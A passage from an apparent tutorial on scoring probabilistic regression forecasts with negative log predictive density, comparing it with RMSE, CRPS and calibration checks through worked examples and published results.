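The tutorial *LOO-CV on transformed data* makes the same point by scoring one model on both y and log y. It uses leave-one-out scores, in which each observation is predicted from a fit to the others. Over 30 observations, the log predictive densities summed to −102.50 for y and −46.57 for log y. The NLPDs per observation are therefore 3.417 and 1.552, although the two forecasts are identical.

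Omitting the correction for a change of variable can reverse a comparison on real data. Gelman and Vehtari (2021), in *Worldcup continuous vs discrete*, modelled the goal differences in the 64 matches of the 2014 football World Cup. Without the correction, a Gaussian model of the square root of the goal difference (keeping its sign) seemed to score 32.5 nats better in total than a Gaussian model of the difference itself. With the correction, it scored 7.2 nats worse, with a standard error of 5.5. To make the correction, they computed the probability that each model gave to the whole interval of values that round to the observed difference. Adding a Jacobian term would not have worked, because the slope of the square root is infinite at zero and some matches end in a draw.

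### A reference forecast as the zero point

An NLPD of 3.519 says little by itself. Subtracting the score of a simple reference forecast on the same test points gives the number a meaningful zero. The usual reference in Gaussian process research is a Gaussian with the mean m and standard deviation s of the training outcomes, used for every test point:

standardised score = NLPD of the model − NLPD of N(m, s²)

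Researchers call this difference the mean standardised log loss, and it is negative when the model scores better than the reference. If the training outcomes in the example above had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the reference would score 3.722 on the three test points. The Gaussian model's standardised score would be −0.203, which means that the geometric mean of the densities it gave the outcomes was 1.22 times the reference's. The log model's standardised score would be −0.128. Changing the units shifts the model's score and the reference's score by the same amount, so the standardised score does not change.

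Standardised scores still need a Jacobian term when models are fitted on different scales. A Gaussian fitted to log y and a Gaussian fitted to y are different forecasts, so scores standardised against them have different zero points. Converting every model's score to the scale of y and then subtracting the score of one common reference avoids this. The reference's mean and standard deviation must also come from the training data, because estimating them from the test outcomes would fit the reference to the same data used to score it.

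Vehtari considers that a regression model that can't beat such a constant forecast has learned nothing useful from its inputs. But the constant forecast can be too easy to beat, especially for time series. Suppose a river's temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees over the year, but its change from one day to the next has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The constant Gaussian scores about 3.72, while a Gaussian centred on yesterday's temperature with a standard deviation of 1 scores about 1.42. A model that scores 1.72 beats the constant forecast by 2 nats but is still 0.3 nats worse than the forecast based on yesterday's temperature.

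### Separate densities or one joint density

The definition of NLPD used so far scores each test point separately. A model can also give one joint density for all the test outcomes, and the tester can take its negative logarithm and divide by the number of points. Vehtari calls the two versions the pointwise and the joint log predictive density.

Only the joint score depends on the forecast correlations between outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts two outcomes, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them.

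| Outcomes | Separate score per point | Joint score per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.419 | 0.767 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.419 | 5.504 |

The separate scores are identical, although a model in which the outcomes are positively correlated gives the second pair a very low joint density. A model that treated the outcomes as independent would score 1.419 per point in all four cells. The correlation matters when the user cares about a combination of the outcomes. For example, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.95 if the correlation is 0.9 and 1.41 if it is zero. An electricity company that plans for a whole day's demand therefore has reason to check the joint forecast as well as the 24 hourly ones.

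The joint score also measures how well a model learns from earlier test outcomes. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(y₁, …, y_N | D) = Σ log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, D)

so each outcome gets the density it would have had if the model had already seen the ones before it. Suppose a new thermometer has an unknown constant offset with a standard deviation of 1, and each reading adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasting 100 readings separately gives an expected score of 1.766 each. The joint score is 1.442 per reading, because the first few readings reveal most of the offset. A table that lists 1.766 for one method and 1.442 for another could be comparing the same forecasts scored in two ways.

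If the offset's standard deviation were only 0.1, the two scores would be 1.424 and 1.422, and the choice would hardly matter. The gap matters when the test points share an uncertainty that is large relative to their individual noise. The right choice then depends on how the forecasts will be used. Separate scores suit someone who needs each forecast before any test outcomes arrive and doesn't combine the forecasts.

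Joint scoring takes more computation. For a Gaussian process, the joint density of N outcomes involves an N × N covariance matrix, and standard methods take time proportional to N³. Steinert and Ginsbourger reduce the computation with an iterative method that avoids building the full matrix, and use it in work on molecular dipole moments, whose components are correlated.

### Rounded and repeated values

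Computers store every measurement to a finite precision, and many outcomes repeat exactly. Prices have two decimals, counts are whole numbers, and daily rainfall is often zero. A forecaster can exploit this by placing a very narrow spike of density on a recurring value.

Suppose 5% of the test outcomes equal exactly 7, and a forecast scores 1.419 on average, both at 7 and elsewhere. The forecaster now moves 1% of the probability into a Gaussian spike at 7 with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. The score at 7 drops to about −8.3. Everywhere else the densities shrink by a factor of 0.99, which raises the score by only 0.01 nats. The average NLPD falls from 1.419 to 0.943. Narrowing the spike to 10⁻¹² lowers it to 0.252, and narrowing it further lowers it without limit. The forecaster has learned something useful, that 7 recurs, but making the spike narrower adds nothing to that knowledge.

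Kohonen and Suomela used this exploit in the 2005 challenge. The targets in the Gaze task were whole numbers between 122 and 1,000. They started with an ordinary regression with Gaussian error on two of the 12 inputs, divided the Gaussian into six brackets, and replaced the highest bracket with peaks on the whole numbers. Each peak was 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide and had a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰. Double-precision numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so the peaks were almost as narrow as a computer can represent. Their entry came second. They later recommended that future challenges use CRPS instead of NLPD or alongside it.

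A target that hit one of the peaks scored −23.4, although each peak contained a probability of only about 0.003 (its width times its density), and a probability of 0.003 scores 5.8. The difference follows from the additivity that Polson and Zantedeschi require of a score, which lets us split the prediction into two stages and add their scores. Predicting the right whole number scores 5.8, and then predicting that only zeros follow the decimal point scores −29.2.

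The exploit can happen without anyone intending it. *C2FAR* (2023), which introduces a neural network for forecasting time series, warns that flexible density models trained to maximise likelihood may use their parameters just to create spikes. It also reports that some practitioners believed rescaling discrete data makes them continuous, but repeated values are still repeated after rescaling. The C2FAR network divides the range into bins within bins, so the width of the smallest bin limits how narrow a spike can be.

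The remedy for the tester is to score the probability of the interval that rounds to the recorded value. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and the data are rounded to steps of width Δ, the score is

−(1/N) Σ log [F(yₙ + Δ/2) − F(yₙ − Δ/2)]

This is a score for probabilities, so it can't fall below zero. A spike gains nothing from being narrower than the interval.

*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) has an example in which scoring a continuous model by interval probabilities instead of density changes which model scores better. A crude radiation test kit returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The true discrete model has an expected NLPD of 0.325. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, scored by its density, gets 0.271 and appears better. Its advantage would grow if the readings were in roentgens instead of milliroentgens, because the density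 would rise by a factor of 1,000 while the discrete probabilities stayed the same. The paper gives this factor as a million. Scored by the probabilities of the intervals that round to 0 and 1, the Gaussian gets 0.395, which is worse than the discrete model's score.

When the forecast is wide compared with the rounding interval, the interval's probability is close to the density times the interval's width, Δ. For whole numbers Δ is 1, so the density itself approximates the probability. In Gelman and Vehtari's World Cup models, the standard deviation was about 1.5 goals, and scoring the Gaussian model by density instead of probability changed its total over 64 matches by only 0.2 nats. They could then compare it with models built for counts, the best of which was 1.9 nats better in total, with a standard error of 1.7. The approximation fails for the radiation kit, where the Gaussian's density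 at 0 is 1.33 but the probability of rounding to 0 is 0.904.

Testers sometimes use bins wider than the rounding. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, collected forecasts as samples and used a log score on binned counts as a secondary measure. Its organisers avoided smoothing the samples into a density because the result is unstable, particularly with many zeros. They also warn that binning makes the score improper, since a forecaster can gain by moving samples towards the most popular bin. Binning alone leaves the log score proper, although the score then ignores how the forecast spreads probability within a bin. The forecaster can gain because the organisers add an extra sample to each bin to avoid zeros, which pulls every forecast slightly towards an even spread. With 1,000 samples and 11 bins, a forecaster who believes that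 one bin has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.01 each can gain about 0.0004 nats by compensating for this pull.

Some outcomes have both a point mass and a continuous part. Rainfall, for example, is either exactly zero or some positive amount, so a forecast can give a probability to zero and a density to positive amounts. The scores are comparable if every model treats the same values as point masses. A simpler method is to score every forecast on the probability it gives to the interval of values that round to the recorded one, because this puts discrete, continuous and mixed forecasts on the same scale. Observations that are rounded more coarsely need wider intervals.

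## Reading the score beside RMSE

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between a point forecast and the outcome. Papers on regression often report it beside NLPD. In some tables NLPD adds almost no information beyond RMSE, while in others the two rank the models in opposite orders. The reader can work out which kind of table it is with a little algebra.

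### When the two must agree

Suppose a model forecasts every test point with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation σ, and its point forecast is the Gaussian's mean. Averaging the Gaussian score over the test points gives

NLPD = ½ log(2πσ²) + RMSE²/(2σ²)

With σ fixed, NLPD rises with RMSE, so two models that share a σ rank in the same order on both measures. The same reduction in RMSE lowers NLPD less when σ is larger. For example, cutting RMSE from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers NLPD by 0.095 nats if σ is 1, but only by 0.011 if σ is 3.

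If each model has its own σ, the value that gives the lowest NLPD on the test points is the RMSE itself. Substituting it gives

NLPD = ½ log(2πe) + log RMSE = 1.419 + log RMSE

Cutting RMSE by 10% then lowers the NLPD by 0.105 nats, whatever the starting RMSE, and halving the RMSE lowers it by 0.693 nats.

This "constant-width score" is useful for reading published tables because anyone can compute it from the RMSE column. It is the lowest NLPD that a Gaussian forecast with the same means and a constant width can achieve on the same test points. If a model's NLPD is higher, its widths or shapes have worsened its score, whereas a lower NLPD means the model has gained by varying its widths or by using a better shape than the Gaussian. Gains and losses can cancel, so an NLPD equal to the constant-width score doesn't prove that the widths are right.

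### When they disagree

Test points often differ in how predictable they are. Suppose half of them have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half have noise with a standard deviation of 2, and two models predict the mean perfectly. Both have an RMSE of 1.458. If one model uses 1.458 as its standard deviation everywhere, it scores 1.796. If the other uses the correct standard deviation at each point, it scores 1.419, which is 0.377 nats better.

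The shape of the noise matters too. A Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace density is 0.707 at the centre, against 0.399 for the Gaussian, and 18 times the Gaussian density four standard deviations out. If the noise is Laplace, a Laplace forecast scores 1.347 on average and a Gaussian one 1.419, although their RMSEs are identical.

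Effects like these can outweigh a difference in accuracy, and Deshpande and colleagues built two experiments that show this. In one, the true curve is sin(2x), with x between −5 and 5 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, and two Gaussian processes learn it from 100 points. Each model has a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. One model's kernel is periodic, which suits a sine wave, but the experimenters fixed its noise variance at 1.6, 16 times the true value. The other has a squared-exponential kernel and estimates all its settings from the data. Its predictions miss the wave and fall back towards a flat line at zero. On 10,000 test points the periodic model has an RMSE of 0.355 and the flat one 0.737, yet the flat one has the better NLPD.

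The formula above explains the reversal. With an RMSE of 0.355 and a predictive variance of 1.6, the periodic model's Gaussian forecast scores about 1.19, while the flat model can reach 1.11 if its width matches its errors. The periodic model loses because its forecasts are about 3.6 times too wide. If their width equalled its RMSE, it would score 0.38 and win by 0.7 nats. The example shows that a reversal is possible, but it relies on a noise level that few modellers would choose.

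The linear experiment doesn't have this weakness, because maximum likelihood sets every free parameter and there are 100,000 training observations. The outcomes follow a Laplace distribution centred on x with a standard deviation of 1, for x between 0 and 25. One model has the right mean and the wrong noise, and the other has the right noise and a wrong intercept of 0.45.

| Centre of the forecast | Noise | RMSE | NLPD |
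|---|---|---|---|
| θx | Gaussian | 1.000 | 1.420 |
| 0.45 + θx | Laplace | 1.025 | 1.389 |

With 395,000 test points, chance can't explain either difference. The standard error of each NLPD is 0.002, and the 95% intervals for the two RMSEs don't overlap.

The true distribution would have an NLPD of 1.347. The Gaussian model's wrong shape adds about 0.072 nats to that. The Laplace model's wrong mean adds only 0.042, because its slope drops to about 0.973 and partly offsets the error in the intercept. Its forecasts are too high by 0.45 at x = 0 and too low by about 0.2 at x = 25. RMSE reflects only the error in the mean, while NLPD reflects both errors, and the wrong shape raises it more. A Laplace model without the forced intercept would match the Gaussian model's RMSE and have a lower NLPD.

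Deshpande and colleagues add that two distributions can be close in KL divergence while their means are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a forecast puts 99.9% of its probability on that distribution and the other 0.1% around 10,000. Its expected NLPD is only 0.001 nats worse than the true distribution's, but its mean is 10 instead of 0, so its RMSE is about 10 instead of 1. They conclude that researchers should state what they want from a forecast and choose a measure that fits, and they suggest squared error for someone who wants the mean.

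### The objection that NLPD mixes two things

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) objects that NLPD depends on both the accuracy of the predicted mean and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so a method can improve its NLPD while its uncertainty estimates get worse. The paper's example is an influential comparison in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Dropout switches off random units of a neural network during training. Gal and Ghahramani also leave it on during prediction, so that repeated passes give different outputs, and treat the spread of those outputs as uncertainty about the model.

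In a comparison with two other methods on ten public data sets, dropout had the best NLPD on all ten. But as Sluijterman and colleagues point out, it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them, so its better NLPD doesn't show that its uncertainty estimates were better.

The constant-width score can be used to split a change in NLPD approximately into two parts. The change in log RMSE is the part due to accuracy, and the remainder comes from the widths and shapes of the forecasts. The table compares dropout with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), the stronger of the two competing methods, on five of the data sets.

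| Data set | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | Change in NLPD | Change in log RMSE | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 | 5.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.80 | 1.66 | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 | 1.11 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

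On the protein data, dropout's better accuracy explains its whole gain over PBP. On the energy data, dropout's widths or shapes were slightly worse than PBP's even though its NLPD was better, which is what Sluijterman and colleagues warn about. Accuracy doesn't explain most of the gain on Boston housing, but the standard errors of the two NLPDs are 0.09 and 0.06, so it may be chance. On the yacht data, PBP was more accurate but had the worse NLPD. Its NLPD was 0.19 above its constant-width score, while dropout's was 0.03 above.

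These splits are rough because the published figures are averages over several random divisions of the data. On most of the ten data sets, dropout's NLPD is within a few hundredths of its constant-width score. This is expected, because Gal and Ghahramani tuned the noise level to maximise the log-likelihood on validation data, which moves the overall width towards the typical size of the errors.

Another part of the objection can't be remedied this way. A forecast's variance combines noise in the observations with uncertainty about the model, and NLPD depends only on the total. A forecast with a noise variance of 0.9 and a model variance of 0.1 scores the same as one with those values swapped. The split matters to someone who wants to know where more data would help, or who uses model uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend testing it on simulated data,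 for which the tester knows the true function and noise.

### Diagnostics for the widths

A remainder in the table above could come from forecasts that are too wide or too narrow. The quickest way to find out is the mean squared standardised error, which is the average of (y − μ)²/σ² over the test points. It should be near 1. A higher value means that the forecasts are too narrow overall, and a lower value that they are too wide. For Gaussian forecasts it is also one of the components of NLPD:

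NLPD = 0.919 + mean of log σ + ½ × mean squared standardised error

If the mean squared standardised error is c, multiplying every σ by √c would bring that error to 1 and lower the NLPD on the same test points by ½(c − 1 − log c). The reduction is 0.807 nats when c is 4, where the forecasts are half as wide as they should be, and 0.002 nats when c is 1.1.

Interval coverage is a similar check that doesn't assume a Gaussian. The tester counts how many outcomes fall inside a central interval of their forecasts, such as the 80% interval. Measured coverage is noisy on small test sets. With 200 independent test points, the 80% intervals of a perfectly calibrated model will usually cover between 74% and 86% of outcomes.

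Both checks are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier example, half the points have noise of 0.5, half have noise of 2, and the model uses 1.458 for all of them. The mean squared standardised error is exactly 1 and the 80% intervals cover 82% of the outcomes, so both checks look fine, but the intervals cover nearly 100% of the quiet points and 65% of the noisy ones. Sluijterman and colleagues give a similar example, and add that a modeller can often reach the right average coverage just by tuning one noise parameter. The remedy is to repeat the checks within groups, for example by season or forecast width. Signed coverage errors can also cancel across data sets, so the tester should average their absolute values, as Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) do in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*.

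A histogram of the probability integral transform gives more detail than either the NLPD or RMSE. The transform's value at each test point is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the observed y. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Fault in a Gaussian forecast | Share in the lowest tenth | Share in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
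| None | 10% | 10% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 26% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Mean too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 39% |

A U-shaped histogram points to forecasts that are too narrow, a hump to forecasts that are too wide, and a slope to bias. For counts, F jumps at each whole number, so the tester draws a random value between the forecast probability of a count below the outcome and that of a count at or below it. Landsgesell and colleagues caution that an even histogram describes the forecasts on average and doesn't establish that individual forecasts are calibrated.

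None of these checks should be used to rank models, because a forecast that ignores every input can pass them all. In a chapter on forecast verification, Thorarinsdottir likewise separates tools for ranking competing forecasters from tools for understanding a single method.

### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes*, Rozalén Sarmiento, Kochankovski and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian processes to predict the mass excess of atomic nuclei, which is the difference between a nucleus's mass and a whole number of mass units, expressed as an energy. They trained on 75% of 2,353 measured nuclei and tested on the rest. All three models in the table start from a standard physical formula for nuclear masses and differ in their kernels.

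| Kernel | RMSE (keV) | NLPD | 1.419 + log RMSE | Mean squared standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-3/2, 10 features | 188.8 | 6.638 | 6.660 | 1.096 |
| Squared-exponential, 13 features | 261.9 | 6.581 | 6.987 | 0.678 |
| Matérn-1/2, 13 features | 251.9 | 7.076 | 6.948 | 0.493 |

The model with the lowest RMSE doesn't have the lowest NLPD. The squared-exponential model makes larger errors, but its NLPD is lower by 0.057 nats. That difference is small, and the paper gives no standard errors, so the order of the two could be chance. The squared-exponential model's NLPD is also 0.41 nats below its constant-width score, so it must be giving wider forecasts where its errors are large. That fits the paper's map of its scores, in which the worst predictions are for light nuclei and for the most unusual isotopes of each element. The Matérn-1/2 model's forecasts are too wide, and rescaling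 them would lower its NLPD by about 0.10 nats.

The same paper contains a much more extreme disagreement between RMSE and NLPD, in a task of interpolating the angles that describe how a neutron scatters off a proton. In one channel, a model with no physics built in had an RMSE of 0.026 degrees and an NLPD of 508, while a physics-guided model had an RMSE of 0.030 degrees and an NLPD of −4.53. The mean squared standardised error was 1,020 for the first model and 1.00 for the second, and half of 1,020 accounts for practically all of the 508. Each channel had only two test points, though, so an NLPD this large shows little more than that the model was severely overconfident on at least one of them.

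Piantino and Lopes (2026), in *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model*, give an example where RMSE and NLPD rank two methods differently for a known reason. Their model divides a time series into regimes. To stop it from finding too many, they fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1, two to three times their estimates for the US Treasury yield. Fitted to 2,251 days of that yield, the model had an RMSE of 0.061 and an NLPD of −1.179. A rival method, which fits a separate local Gaussian process around each point, had a worse RMSE of 0.092 but a better NLPD of −1.219.

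A constant width of 0.1 with an RMSE of 0.061 gives an NLPD of −1.20, close to the reported figure, so the fixed noise level explains almost all of the result. With a width equal to its RMSE, the regime model would have scored −1.39, the best score. These scores were computed on the data used for fitting, so they measure fit rather than forecasting ability. Piantino and Lopes acknowledge the trade-off and recommend versions that estimate the noise to anyone who wants predictions.

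### The point forecast that RMSE rewards

The mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. The two are equal for a symmetric forecast, but many outcomes are skewed. If log y is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the median of y is 1 and the mean is 1.649. The forecast with the best RMSE is the mean, which is too high 69% of the time.

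RMSE depends on which point forecast is taken from the distribution, and this causes a common mistake with models fitted to log y. Exponentiating the forecast mean of log y gives the median of y, whose RMSE in this example is 2.26, against 2.16 for the mean. Comparing the median from one model with the mean from another can favour the second model even if their forecast distributions are identical. NLPD avoids this problem because it is calculated from the forecast density and doesn't require a point forecast.

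The mean can also be a value that almost never occurs. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate this with outcomes on two separate branches, where the mean lies in the empty space between them. Suppose half the outcomes come from a Gaussian centered at −3 and half from one centered at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast with both peaks scores 1.419. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance scores 2.531, more than a nat worse, but both forecasts have a mean of zero and an RMSE of 3.04. According to Landsgesell and colleagues, the main benchmarks for models that predict from tabular data still rely largely on RMSE and related measures, even though several of the models now output whole distributions.

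Counts pose a different problem because their variance grows with their mean. Suppose the number of calls a help desk gets each hour follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 in quiet hours and 200 in busy hours, and quiet and busy hours are equally common.

| Forecast rates | RMSE | Expected NLPD above the truth's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 200 (correct) | 10.05 | 0 |
| 4 and 200 | 10.15 | 0.307 |
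| 2 and 210 | 12.29 | 0.121 |

Doubling the forecast rate in quiet hours raises RMSE by 1%, while a 5% error in busy hours raises it by 22%. NLPD penalizes the quiet-hour mistake more, because it measures each error relative to the variation expected in that hour. RMSE is the better guide if each misjudged call matters more the further off the forecast is, as it may for someone planning staff numbers.

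### CRPS and credit for near misses

CRPS lies between the two measures. It scores the whole distribution, as NLPD does, but in the units of the outcome, like RMSE. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

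| Standard deviation of a Gaussian forecast | Error | NLPD | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.419 | 2.437 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.384 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 448.616 | 2.944 |

The CRPS of a bad miss is at most the distance missed plus the forecast's spread, so CRPS penalises overconfidence far less than NLPD does. *Improving probabilistic wind speed forecasting using M-Rice distribution and spatial data integration* (2023) summarises two complaints about the log score in the wind-power literature. Some authors find its penalties for extremes too high, and others object that it is local.

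*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example that shows the second complaint on its own. Three forecasters divide possible wind production into five intervals, and all assign a probability of 0.6 to the middle interval, where the actual production falls. The ranked probability score in the table is the version of CRPS for ordered categories.

| Forecast | NLPD | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
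|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

NLPD is the same for all three forecasts. The Brier score differs between them, but it doesn't depend on the order of the intervals, and it ranks the evenly spread forecast first. Only the ranked probability score is best for the forecast that puts the remaining 0.4 next to the outcome.

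Kohonen and Suomela argue for giving credit for probability placed near the outcome. In practice nobody submits the true distribution, so a contest needs a score that ranks imperfect forecasts sensibly, as well as being proper. They show that a distance-sensitive rule such as CRPS avoids many of the problems they found with NLPD. For example, CRPS does not reward making a spike of probability ever narrower, because that hardly changes the cumulative distribution.

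Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that CRPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median even if they had very little probability under the forecast. With the two-peaked forecast, an outcome of 3, at the top of a peak, gets a CRPS of 1.56. An outcome of 0, in the empty middle, gets a better CRPS of 1.36, although its forecast density is only about 10⁻⁸. The NLPDs are 0.919 and 18.2 respectively. CRPS is still strictly proper, so if the two-peaked forecast is true, it gets a better average CRPS than the single Gaussian (1.64 against 1.82). But the CRPS of an individual outcome doesn't measure how surprising that outcome was under the forecast.

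Another argument for locality is that how well a bettor did, or how long a coded message was, depends only on the probability given to what happened. The logarithmic score is essentially the only score that is both local and proper. Distance between outcomes can also be hard to define. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues against using the ranked probability score for football, where it treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is.

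Even for numerical outcomes, distance depends on the scale. Suppose one forecaster predicts 1,200 infections in a city that has 1,000 and is exactly right about a village that has 10. A second is exactly right about the city but predicts 30 in the village. Their average absolute errors are 100 and 10, so the second forecaster wins. On a log scale the errors are 0.09 and 0.55, so the first wins. Bosse (2024) found that taking logarithms before scoring real COVID-19 forecasts changed the ranking of the forecasters, and argues that relative error suits epidemics better because they grow exponentially. Du points out that the log score's ranking doesn't depend on the scale, because a smooth change of scale shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount.

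Whether near misses deserve credit depends on what the forecast is for. A grid operator who buys reserve power by the megawatt loses more the further off the forecast is, and CRPS reflects that. Someone who insures against rare events, or who asks which of two models the data support, needs accurate probabilities, including the small ones, so NLPD is the better choice. *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the forecast-scoring software scoringrules, explains that a set of simulated outcomes is enough to compute CRPS, but the log score also needs an assumption about the density between them.

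CRPS doesn't always rank models the same way as NLPD, or the same way as RMSE. On the fitted Treasury data above, the regime model had the better CRPS (0.037 to 0.046) as well as the better RMSE. When Piantino and Lopes forecast the yield five days ahead through 2024, a version of their model with estimated noise and a separate mean for each regime had a lower RMSE than an ordinary Gaussian process (0.595 to 0.614) but a higher CRPS (0.377 to 0.347). The model's coverage explains the higher CRPS, since every outcome of the year fell inside its 95% intervals, when about one in twenty should have fallen outside.

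### What to report together

The earlier example of y = x + e, where forecasters can see x but not e, shows how the measures complement one another. The values are exact expectations.

| Forecast | RMSE | NLPD | Mean squared standardised error | Coverage of 80% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x, 1), correct | 1.000 | 1.419 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.564 |
| N(x, 4), too wide | 1.000 | 1.737 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.656 |
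| N(x, 0.25), too narrow | 1.000 | 2.226 | 4.00 | 48% | 0.610 |
| N(0, 2), ignores x | 1.414 | 1.766 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.798 |
| N(−x, 5), wrong sign | 2.236 | 2.224 | 1.00 | 80% | 1.262 |

The too-narrow forecast and the wrong-sign forecast have almost the same NLPD, but they differ in the other columns. The too-narrow forecast has the best possible RMSE but fails both calibration checks, so widening its predictive distributions would fix it. The wrong-sign forecast passes both checks, but its RMSE is worse than that of the forecast that ignores x, so the problem is in its means.

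A table of regression results should report NLPD and RMSE for every model and for a simple reference forecast, and specify whether the RMSE uses the predictive mean or median. Two more columns can hold the mean squared standardised error and the coverage at one or two levels, preferably with the average interval width. Histograms of F(y) for the leading models can go in an appendix. If the user cares how far the forecast is from the outcome, the table should also include CRPS, computed on the scale where that distance matters.

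*Bayesian Nonparametric Mixed-Effect ODEs with Gaussian Processes* (Martinelli, Sinelnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports RMSE, NLPD, CRPS and the error in 95% coverage for models of systems that change over time. One setting in its model controls how strictly the fitted curves must obey the learned equations. Making it stricter lowered RMSE, but at the strictest value NLPD and coverage got worse. Tuning the setting on RMSE alone would have selected that value, despite its poorer uncertainty estimates.

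## When the predictive density has no closed form

A Bayesian model's predictive density is the likelihood averaged over the posterior. If f is the latent value at a test point, the average is

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | D) df

The predictive density has a short formula for regression with Gaussian noise. For most other models it has no closed form, meaning no exact formula in standard functions.

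### Two separate difficulties

Shang and Chan (2013), in *On Approximate Inference for Generalized Gaussian Process Models*, divide prediction into two steps, either of which can lack a closed form. The first finds the posterior of the latent values at the training inputs. The second finds the distribution of the latent value at the new input and averages the likelihood over that distribution.

The first step, finding the posterior, is easy only when the prior and the likelihood have a product with a known form. The posterior is proportional to that product, so its logarithm is the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, and the sum of two quadratics is quadratic, so a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian likelihood give a Gaussian posterior. The log probability of a yes/no outcome is not quadratic in f, so the posterior is not Gaussian, as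 *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains for classification. The usual remedy is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian.

The second step can still lack a closed form, but it is a much smaller problem because scoring one test point usually involves a single latent value, while the posterior over the training points may have thousands of dimensions. *Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2013) therefore recommends computing it by numerical integration.

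### Which likelihoods have a formula

| Observation | Latent value and its prior | Posterior in a simple form? | Formula for the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, known variance | Mean, Gaussian | Yes | Yes, a Gaussian |
| Yes/no, probit link | Gaussian | No | Yes, if the posterior is replaced by a Gaussian |
| Yes/no, logit link | Gaussian | No | No |
| Poisson count | Rate, gamma | Yes | Yes, a negative binomial |
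| Poisson count | Log rate, Gaussian | No | No |
| Student-t noise | Centre, Gaussian | No | No |
| Gaussian noise, varying variance | Mean and log variance, both Gaussian | No | No |

The first row only requires adding the noise variance to the latent variance, as described earlier.

A link function connects an unbounded latent value to a probability. The probit link sets the probability of "yes" to Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This equals the probability that a standard normal variable z falls below f. If f is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then z − f is Gaussian with mean −μ and variance 1 + σ², and the probability that it is negative is

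p(yes | D) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

With a latent mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the averaged forecast is Φ(0.707), or 0.760. A plug-in forecast that uses only the latent mean gives Φ(1), or 0.841. The averaged forecast scores 0.274 if the event happens and 1.428 if it doesn't, while the plug-in forecast scores 0.173 and 1.841. When 0.760 is the correct probability, ignoring the uncertainty worsens the score by 0.022 nats on average.

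The penalty for a confident mistake grows quickly with the latent variance. With a latent mean of 3 and a variance of 9, the plug-in probability of success is 0.999 and the averaged probability is 0.829, so a failure scores 6.608 with the plug-in probability and 1.764 with the averaged one.

The probit formula also works for ordered categories, such as the hazard classes of solvents in *A Gaussian process model for chemoinformatics with application to the hazard classification* (2024). The probability of each category is the difference between two values of Φ, both of which have closed-form averages.

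The logit link uses the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) instead of Φ(f), and the average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no closed form. *MALIBO* (2023), a paper on automated optimisation, therefore replaces the logistic curve with a rescaled probit curve, which has a similar shape. A common version of this approximation evaluates the logistic function at μ/√(1 + πσ²/8). For a Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and variance σ² = 1, it gives 0.700, close to the exact 0.697, while the plug-in probability is 0.731.

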